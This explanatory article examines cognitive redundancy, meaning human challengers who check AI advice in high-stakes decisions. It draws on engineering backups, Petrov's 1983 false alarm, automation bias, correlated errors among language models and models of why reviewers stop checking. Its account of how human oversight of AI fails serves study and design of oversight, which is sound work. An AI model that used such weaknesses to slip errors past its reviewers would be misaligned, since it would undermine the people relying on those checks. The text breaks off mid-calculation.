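# Cognitive redundancy in human-AI teams: keeping people able to challenge machine advice in high-stakes decisions

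## What cognitive redundancy means

Cognitive redundancy means keeping a human judgment in a decision that an AI system also makes or advises on, as a check that can be right when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who reads a scan before opening the software's reading provides such a check. So does an intelligence officer who reads the source documents before accepting a machine-written summary, provided the officer has time and somebody acts on what the officer finds. A challenger is a person whose role includes questioning the machine's answer before anyone acts on it. A challenger's useful contribution is an independent judgment, meaning one formed without seeing the machine's answer and, ideally, from different evidence.

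Cognitive redundancy has no settled definition in research. The more established term is "human redundancy", which refers to people checking other people. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the examples of two radiologists who read the same mammogram and two physicians who calculate the same drug dose. A 2010 thesis, *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, takes a similar idea from theorists of high-reliability organisations, who use "redundancy" for functions that duplicate or overlap. A working paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, opposes long stretches of single-pilot flying partly because they remove the "monitoring, cross-checking and operating redundancy" of a second pilot. Cognitive redundancy applies the same idea to a pair in which one member is a machine.

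Research on learning uses "redundancy" in a more negative sense, to mean presenting the same content in several forms, which can hinder learning. *Learning quantum properties with informationally redundant external representations* (2025) describes the standard finding that people learn better from pictures with spoken text than from pictures with spoken text and a printed copy of it. The copy takes up attention and adds nothing. A human reviewer who merely retraces the machine's reasoning could be redundant in the same way.

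### Backups that fail together

In engineering, an element is redundant if a backup can take over when it fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a reliable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer as true, so that the system could be more dependable than any of its parts.

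Multiplying two components' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if the failure of one has no bearing on the failure of the other. In that case, a component and backup that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period have a 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001, chance of both failing. The backup cuts the risk ten-thousandfold. Regulators who demand fewer than one failure in a billion hours rely on this kind of calculation because no laboratory test could establish such a figure directly.

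A single cause often disables a system and its backups together. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747, which can fly on a single engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, each of which had its own pumps and fluid. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer and the backup ran the same software, and both shut down because of a number too large for the software to handle.

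Engineers call this common-cause or common-mode failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact". A person and a machine can lose their independence in similar ways. They may rely on the same evidence, as when a radiologist and a program read the same chest X-ray. The machine's answer may also be the common cause. According to *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a flawed AI system can induce correlated errors in several operators at once. When that happens, five reviewers who have all read the same bad recommendation provide much less protection than five independent reviewers.

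Another difficulty from Downer's account also applies to people, which is that a backup can fail while it sits idle. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control, in which a reserve part did so little that it could break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. A reviewer who rarely needs to intervene is in a similar position, because nobody learns that the checking has lapsed until the machine errs.

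The other difficulty is deciding which element to believe. Von Neumann's majority vote needs at least three voters, so when one person and one machine disagree, someone with authority has to settle it. Aircraft designers often leave that decision to the pilot, who depends on dials and sensors that can also fail. In many human-AI teams, the person who serves as the backup also chooses between the two answers.

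### Petrov's decision in 1983

Human judgment has frequently averted nuclear incidents, according to Chatham House (2022), a London institute for international affairs. The best-known case involves Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding the bunker near Moscow that received signals from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. According to Chatham House, the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was real and to tell his superiors.

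Petrov had little other evidence. Radar showed nothing, but ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) explain in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the satellites were meant to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to about 30. Petrov decided in under five minutes, before radar could have detected a real attack. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. Accounts of the other satellites conflict. Chatham House reports that their readings matched the first one's, while Forden and colleagues describe only Cosmos 1382, the satellite watching the American missile fields at the time.

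Petrov's strongest reason for doubt came from his training, independently of the satellites. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so a handful seemed a strange way to start a war. He had also spent several weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the satellites had a patchy record. Even the top reliability rating bothered him, because the system should not have been able to produce it in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles came.

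The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected it towards the satellite when the sun, the base and the satellite were aligned, though they call this a guess. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite, in a different orbit, to back up the existing ones, so that the missile fields were covered from two very different angles, at least one of which would always be free of glare. If that is right, it also counts a little against the version in which several satellites agreed that night. Engineers use backups that work under different conditions to keep a single cause from disabling the whole system. Petrov's belief about how a nuclear war would begin was a similar backup, because a reflection off a cloud could not affect it.

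Accounts differ on how much Petrov changed the outcome. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the popular version, in which he chose not to alert his superiors and so may have saved the world. Korducki reports a less dramatic account from Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the satellite analysis. In his account, alerts moved up the chain of command automatically, Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch, and the Soviet leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig still thinks it took courage to contradict the computers in a service that was proud of them.

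So the case illustrates independent judgment well, but it is poor evidence of how often such judgment works. Several layers of command stood above Petrov, and any of them might have caught the error. He was on duty only because a colleague had fallen ill, and Chatham House doubts that another officer would have examined the data as critically. A collection of near misses is also biased, because it cannot include a case in which every check failed and the war began. Estimating a success rate would require knowing how many false alarms officers passed on and how many true warnings of other kinds people dismissed, and most of those have been forgotten.

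One failure from the same month was recorded. On 1 September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean Air Lines 747 that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had mistaken it on radar for an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, which might have led someone to question the identification, but he was ordered to fire.

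### Presence, responsibility and calibrated trust

Cognitive redundancy is close to three more familiar ideas. The first, "human in the loop," means that a person is present somewhere between the machine's output and the action, but it doesn't specify what that person does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that keeping a human in the loop "guarantees nothing" about the quality of the resulting judgment. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, says that a person whose only function is to approve the machine's actions is a design failure.

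Human oversight is a matter of who is responsible. Amazon, for instance, has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes to its software. This requirement establishes who answers for a fault, but it may not produce a second opinion. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

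Calibrated trust is the hardest of the three to distinguish from redundancy. A person's trust is calibrated when they rely on the machine as much as its accuracy warrants, and much research on human-AI teams aims at this. But suppose a diagnostic program is right in 98 cases out of 100 and a doctor cannot tell which two are wrong. The doctor's best option is to accept every diagnosis. The doctor's trust is then well calibrated, but both errors go through. Redundancy requires the doctor to know or notice something that identifies at least one of them.

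### The vocabulary of failed checks

Most of the research concerns AI-as-advisor, an arrangement in which the AI system makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. The central term in this research is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. The stock example is a driver who can see water ahead but follows the satellite navigation into the river.

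Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following machine advice that is wrong, as when students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exit. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. The difference matters in practice because a wrong recommendation at least gives people something to disagree with.

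Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, and it usually develops after the system has been reliable for a while. For example, an auditor whose software has made no visible mistake since spring stops opening the underlying invoices. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, whose work a Harvard digest summarises, calls this "falling asleep at the wheel" and ties it to incentives, because the better the AI system seems, the less a worker gains from making an effort.

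Researchers also need to report how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad. A single figure is misleading because a person can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong advice) by increasing underreliance (rejecting correct advice), or the reverse. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. A doctor who accepts 95 of 100 correct recommendations and only 20 of 100 wrong ones discriminates well. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. A doctor who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations in both groups has a strong bias towards acceptance and no discrimination. If a warning lowers the second doctor's acceptance to 70 of 100 in both groups, the doctor catches more machine errors but also rejects more good advice, with no improvement in discrimination.

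Petrov's case is ambiguous on this point. Some of his reasons concerned the particular warning he saw, which suggests he was discriminating between real and false alarms. But he also did not completely trust the new system, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), and an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night.

### The argument in four premises

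The case for a human challenger rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The machine makes errors that matter.
2. The person's errors fall at least partly on other cases.
3. The person actually forms a judgment.
4. The person's doubt reaches the decision in time and can stop it.

An error matters if the harm is serious and no later step would easily catch it. A possible recent example is an incident that CNN reported in September 2026 and Keating retells. The American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report using AI, but it is not publicly known how the analyst used it, so it is uncertain how much the AI contributed to the error.

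A challenger who is wrong more often than the machine can still help if they are right on some of the cases the machine gets wrong and can recognise those cases. How much they help depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the machine's. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a set of experiments on AI explanations, describes the ideal team as one whose members' mistakes overlap as little as possible. In its book-review task, the AI's errors correlated with people's much more strongly than in the other tasks, and AI assistance brought smaller gains.

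Forming a judgment takes more than reading the machine's answer and finding it plausible. Two Wharton business school academics quoted in The Straits Times call it "cognitive surrender" when a person simply adopts the AI's judgment as his or her own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems also degrades the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires.

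Finally, a person who doubts the machine's advice must be able to influence the decision. They need enough time to reach a view, a channel to whoever decides, and the standing to delay the decision. Time is often the scarcest of these. The Straits Times reports that the time military targeting takes has shrunk from hours to minutes or even seconds. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody did discover the error, though it isn't known how, but CNN's sources said military planes were already in the air by then.

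## When a second judgment adds information

The value of a second judgment depends on how often it is right and on which cases it gets wrong. Suppose a machine judges whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture and is right 99% of the time. A person judges the same X-rays without seeing the machine's answers and is right 90% of the time. The machine makes 10 errors and the person makes 100.

If the person's and the machine's errors are independent, the person misreads a tenth of the X-rays the machine gets wrong and a tenth of those it gets right. The person therefore repeats 1 of the machine's 10 errors, gets the other 9 right, and misreads 99 of the 990 X-rays that the machine reads correctly. Because a yes/no question has only two answers, they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 9 + 99 = 108 cases. The person is right in 9 of those, or 1 in 12.

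Now suppose the person shares half of the machine's errors, perhaps because some fractures barely show up in the image. The person still makes 100 errors, but the machine also misreads 5 of those X-rays. The two now disagree on the 95 X-rays that only the person misreads and the 5 that only the machine misreads, so the person is right in 5 of 100 disagreements, or 1 in 20.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Half of the machine's errors shared |
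|---|---|---|
| Both right | 891 | 895 |
| Machine wrong, person right | 9 | 5 |
| Machine right, person wrong | 99 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Person right when they disagree | 1 in 12 | 1 in 20 |

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, the two agree on 892 X-rays and are wrong on 1 of them, an error rate of about 0.1%, compared with 1% for the machine alone. If they share half of the machine's errors, they agree on 900 and are wrong on 5, or about 0.6%. Compared with the machine alone, the error rate when they agree is about nine-tenths lower in the first case and less than half lower in the second.

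### Overriding the machine or checking it

A hospital that sided with the person in every disagreement would always be using the person's answers, and its errors would rise from 10 to 100. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to override the machine.

Disagreement between the person and the machine is still a good reason to look again. The chance that the machine misread an X-ray is 1 in 100 for one picked at random, but 1 in 12 for one on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, rechecking the 108 X-rays on which they disagree finds 9 of the machine's 10 errors.

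Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost. Suppose each further check costs *c* and always finds the right answer, and each machine error that goes through costs *L*. If the errors are independent, the hospital spends 108*c* to avert a loss of 9*L*, so checking saves money if *c* is less than *L*/12. If half of the errors are shared, it spends 100*c* to avert a loss of 5*L*, so checking saves money if *c* is less than *L*/20. If a missed error costs £12,000 on average, the hospital should be willing to pay up to £1,000 per check when errors are independent and up to £600 when half are shared. This leaves out the cost of having the person read all 1,000 X-rays to begin with, which the averted losses also have to cover.

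The check has to resolve disagreements correctly, and another reader of the same ability may not be able to. Suppose a second person, also right 90% of the time and independent of both the first reader and the machine, casts the deciding vote in the 108 disagreements. This person correctly backs the first reader in about 8 of the 9 cases where the machine is wrong, but wrongly backs the first reader in about 10 of the 99 where the machine is right. Including the one case that the first reader and the machine both get wrong, the hospital ends up with nearly 12 errors, more than the machine makes alone. A more detailed scan or a specialist would do better. The hybrid confirmation tree, described in a later section, uses a second person in this way, so its value depends on how accurate the people are relative to the machine.

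The 1 in 12 is also an average, and some objections deserve more weight than others. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a formal model of yes/no decisions that includes a measure of "metacognitive sensitivity", which is high for people who are confident when they are right and uncertain when they are wrong. If the person reading X-rays felt certain about 6 of the 9 correct objections and only 6 of the 99 mistaken ones, an objection made with certainty would be right half the time. Specific knowledge that the machine lacks, such as Petrov's knowledge of how an attack would begin, can also make an objection more likely to be right.

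### Counting the same evidence twice

People also have to judge how much the machine's answer should change their own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, either of them working alone would flag 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are healthy, so a person flagged this way has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the two are independent, both would flag the same 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

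But if the doctor and the system read the same X-ray in the same way and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believed it was 83% would be treating the machine's agreement as new evidence when it rests on information the doctor already had, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues built a model to show when this mistake makes the AI's help do more harm than good. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from a pool of equally informative cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the AI reports the average of its own. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who neglects correlation combines the two sets as if λ were zero.

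In a small example using their formulas, suppose the person's background knowledge is worth 10 cues and the person sees 10 more. The AI has 3 cues, 2 of which the person has already seen, so λ is 2/3.

1. The person counts 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 pieces of evidence, although only 21 are distinct.
2. The 2 shared cues get double weight. Any random error in them therefore counts double, and contributes four times as much to the squared error.
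3. The contributions to the squared error are 10 from the background knowledge, 8 from the person's unshared cues, 2 × 4 = 8 from the shared ones and 1 from the new cue, which makes 27. Dividing by 23² gives 0.0510.
4. Without the AI, the person has 20 pieces of evidence, each with a weight of one, and the squared error is 20/20², or 0.0500.

So the AI has made the person's judgment slightly worse, even though it supplied a new cue. A person who allowed for the overlap would have improved a little, to 0.0491.

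A stronger AI reverses the result. The table keeps the overlap at two-thirds and gives the AI more cues.

| AI's cues (already seen by the person) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | **0.0500** | 0.0510 | 0.0769 |
| 9 (6) | 0.0500 | **0.0488** | 0.0526 |
| 12 (8) | 0.0500 | 0.0469 | **0.0455** |

In general, the squared error of the person with the AI is 1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*², where *A* is the amount of evidence the AI has and *T* is the total amount the person thinks there is. The first term is the error if all the AI's evidence were new to the person, and it keeps falling as the AI improves. The second term is the error added by overlap, which levels off because *T* is squared. The benefit of a capable enough AI's evidence therefore outweighs the harm from double counting.

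When the AI has 12 cues, it does best alone, because the person adds only 2 new cues and double-counts the 8 they share. Amin and colleagues conclude that, in their model, there is always some level of AI capability at which the AI alone is the best choice, if people keep ignoring the overlap. This result depends entirely on that mistake, since someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone.

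When overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps a person who neglects correlation. In the example, when overlap is above three-quarters, combining the two judgments is never the best option, so the person should work alone until the AI becomes more capable, and then the AI should take over.

Making the AI bigger may not reduce the overlap. If a larger system draws more cues at random from the same pool, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportion as before. The proportion changes if the system gets a new kind of sensor or record, or if the person starts looking at different things.

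Some evidence suggests that experts make this mistake. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool in the study outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also failed to account for the fact that they and the tool often had the same information, which hurt their performance when the tool was uncertain. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't have, could sometimes make a better partner.

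### Trust, and a test of the model

The radiologists' two mistakes partly offset each other, because giving the AI too little weight also reduces the harm from double counting. The same six researchers work this out in a later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They apply the model to yes/no decisions and add measures of how far the person recognises the overlap and how much they trust the AI. Trust, β, multiplies the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, so someone with a β of 0.5 gives it half the weight they would at full trust, where β is 1.

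For a person who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI does harm if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust the danger starts at an overlap of one half, and with half trust it starts at three-quarters. At an overlap of 0.9, a fully trusting person needs an AI with at least 80% of their own capability before it helps them, and a half-trusting person needs one with 60%. (Capability here is a measure of how much information someone's evidence contains, so it is different from a percentage of correct answers.)

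When the AI is good, people with low trust in it ignore too much useful advice. At an overlap of one half, the AI alone outperforms a half-trusting person once it is 1.41 times as capable as they are, but it must be 1.62 times as capable to outperform a fully trusting person. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task, so telling people to trust a system more could help in one hospital department and do harm in another.

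Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then saw AI advice from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

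Workers' accuracy rose from 61% without AI to 82% with it. Workers advised by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers advised by Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved.

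Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for cases where a worker's first answer differed from the AI's. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The researchers think this is because workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. This is modest but direct evidence that people can tell some of a weaker AI's good answers from its bad ones.

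The test provides much less evidence about double counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at these workers' low level of trust, the model predicts harm only when overlap is above about 0.86. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but they don't show how well workers allow for it. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning. It may be far higher between a radiologist and a program that read the same image. The workers were also answering test questions with nothing serious at stake.

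### Several AI systems that agree

An organisation worried about one AI system's errors might consult several and rely on the system consensus, the answer they agree on. This applies von Neumann's majority vote to AI systems instead of vacuum tubes, and it works only if the systems fail independently.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

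A standard formula from survey statistics converts this kind of correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). It equals *k* when *r* is zero and falls to a single vote when *r* is one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent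 models of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but the effective number of votes was also about 2 on a different task with clearer answers.

Newer and better models may be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three companies' models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent votes. Ten votes from smaller, freely available models counted as about 3.5.

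The effective number measures independence and does not predict a vote's accuracy. A group of excellent models that fail on the same cases can still beat a more varied group of worse ones. In the same experiment, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of eleven strong and weak models, with an effective number of 3.8, reached 91.5%.

Other measurements point the same way, with some variation:

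- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.
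- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, the chance that both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt almost anyone.

If three machines each read X-rays correctly 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about once in a million cases, and a person who objected to their consensus would almost certainly be mistaken. If the three machines make exactly the same 10 errors in 1,000 cases, their consensus is wrong as often as a single machine, and the person's objection is still right 1 time in 12. Real systems fall somewhere in between. A separate problem is that the person may find three machines harder to contradict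 than one.

People make correlated errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provided the equivalent of 4 to 6 independent votes on his sentences. This estimate is rough because it comes from the overall distribution of their answers and assumes the annotators are interchangeable. It still suggests that replacing one of several similar AI systems with a person could add information that another AI system would not.

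### The case against human overrides

The main objection to cognitive redundancy is that when a machine is better than the people checking it, the people usually make its decisions worse. If the X-ray reader can override the machine but can't tell good objections from bad ones, every 12 overrides correct 1 error and create 11.

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled results are in standard deviations, with an effect of about 0.2 considered small and one of about 0.5 medium.

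People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

Two tasks from one of the underlying studies show the difference. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. In classifying bird pictures, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. If so, a challenger needs to be good at the task as well as available.

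Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now old. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), by another team, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right. The combination of person and AI tended to beat either alone when participants got this feedback along with explanations from the AI, but tended to fall short when they got explanations without feedback. This compares different studies, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

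The newest evidence mostly supports the objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35. The estimates are less reliable than the number of papers suggests, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

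Some individual studies find the opposite. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Without help, the reviewers were less accurate than the assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and were more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but gained more from the correct ones. So people who are worse than a machine at a task can still improve on its results.

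The objection applies strongly to giving a person the final decision, as over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis did. It applies less to using the person's disagreement to trigger a further check, which those experiments hardly tested. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain over whichever of the two did better alone, but the result is too uncertain to rely on. Studies with some division of labour also had better results in the 2026 analysis, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish the cause.

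### When errors are rare and very costly

Vaccaro and colleagues themselves reply to the objection by pointing out that many experiments measure overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. In radiology or bail decisions, a few errors may do far more harm than the rest, so it can be worth keeping a person who prevents some of those errors even if overall accuracy falls.

In the X-ray example, if the person's errors are independent of the machine's, siding with the person in every disagreement corrects 9 errors and creates 99. That is worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 11 times as much harm as each new one. If the person shares half of the machine's errors, siding with the person corrects 5 and creates 95, so the ratio has to be more than 19. Missing a fracture is probably not 19 times worse than putting a healthy wrist in a splint, but launching missiles in response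 to a reflection off a cloud is far more than 19 times worse than waiting a few minutes for radar.

The choice of measure can matter even when no error is catastrophic. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used an AI system to mark brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients. Specialists with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. But when they used the AI to check their own draft, they often did better than the AI alone at counting awakenings, and those counts matter to clinicians.

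Keeping a person in the decision helps only if they catch the costly errors. Suppose the machine makes 10 errors, of which 1 is catastrophic and 9 are trivial, and the person misreads 5 of the same cases. If the catastrophic case is among those 5, the person and the machine agree on it and nobody orders a further check. The person has then prevented at most trivial errors. Experiments that measure average accuracy cannot show how often this happens.

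## Why reviewers stop looking, and what they miss

In the X-ray examples, the person read all 1,000 images with the same care, however good the machine was. In practice, a reviewer's attention drifts when a system runs smoothly for a long time, and rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. A careful check also takes effort every time but helps only when the machine is wrong. These problems tend to get worse as the machine gets better. Reviewers also miss errors they do look at, because they don't know enough to recognise them or they give the machine's answer too much weight.

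### Watching a system that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisa Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on automatic control in industry. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator spends most of the shift looking at instruments that show nothing unusual. Bainbridge cited earlier research suggesting that even a highly motivated person can't watch them effectively for more than about half an hour.

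Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured a related effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In half-hour flight simulator sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the varying one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

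Participants who only had to watch for malfunctions caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This suggests that people with several tasks move their attention away from whatever seems to be working well, and that a period of poor performance gives them a reason to check it again. A doctor who checks a program's readings between patients is therefore more likely to miss its errors than someone who only monitors the program, at least over half an hour and with failures as frequent as these.

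### Looking for something rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

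Anyone searching a picture has to decide when to give up. When almost no pictures contain a target, giving up early is almost always right, so people learn to give up sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a find. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that when targets were rare, people missed them more often but raised fewer false alarms. Their response bias changed, while their ability to tell whether a target was present stayed about the same.

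The effect also appears in hospitals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

People who check a machine's answers are looking for its errors, which can be rarer than what they would look for unaided. Suppose a fifth of X-rays show a fracture and the machine misreads 1% of all X-rays. Someone reading the X-rays unaided is looking for something that appears in 1 of every 5, while someone checking the machine is looking for something that appears in 1 of every 100. If the effect applies to machine errors as it does to tools and tumours, which these experiments didn't test, the checker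 will miss errors more often than the unaided reader misses fractures. A later section covers one remedy, which is to plant extra errors so that they are less rare.

### The price of a careful reviewer

Reviewers may also stop checking because they gain too little from it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school modelled this in 2025. In their model, an employer wants a worker to inspect an AI system's output but can't see how carefully the worker does it, so pay has to depend on results. As the AI becomes more reliable, it costs the employer more to keep the worker inspecting. Bastani and Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

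Suppose a hospital pays a reviewer a bonus, *B*, for each X-ray whose final reading is correct. A careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at £1, and it catches any error. The machine is wrong with probability *p*.

1. A reviewer who checks always earns the bonus, and gains *B* − 1 per X-ray.
2. A reviewer who approves everything without looking earns the bonus whenever the machine is right, and gains (1 − *p*)*B* on average.
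3. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *B* − 1 is at least (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that *B* must be at least 1/*p*.

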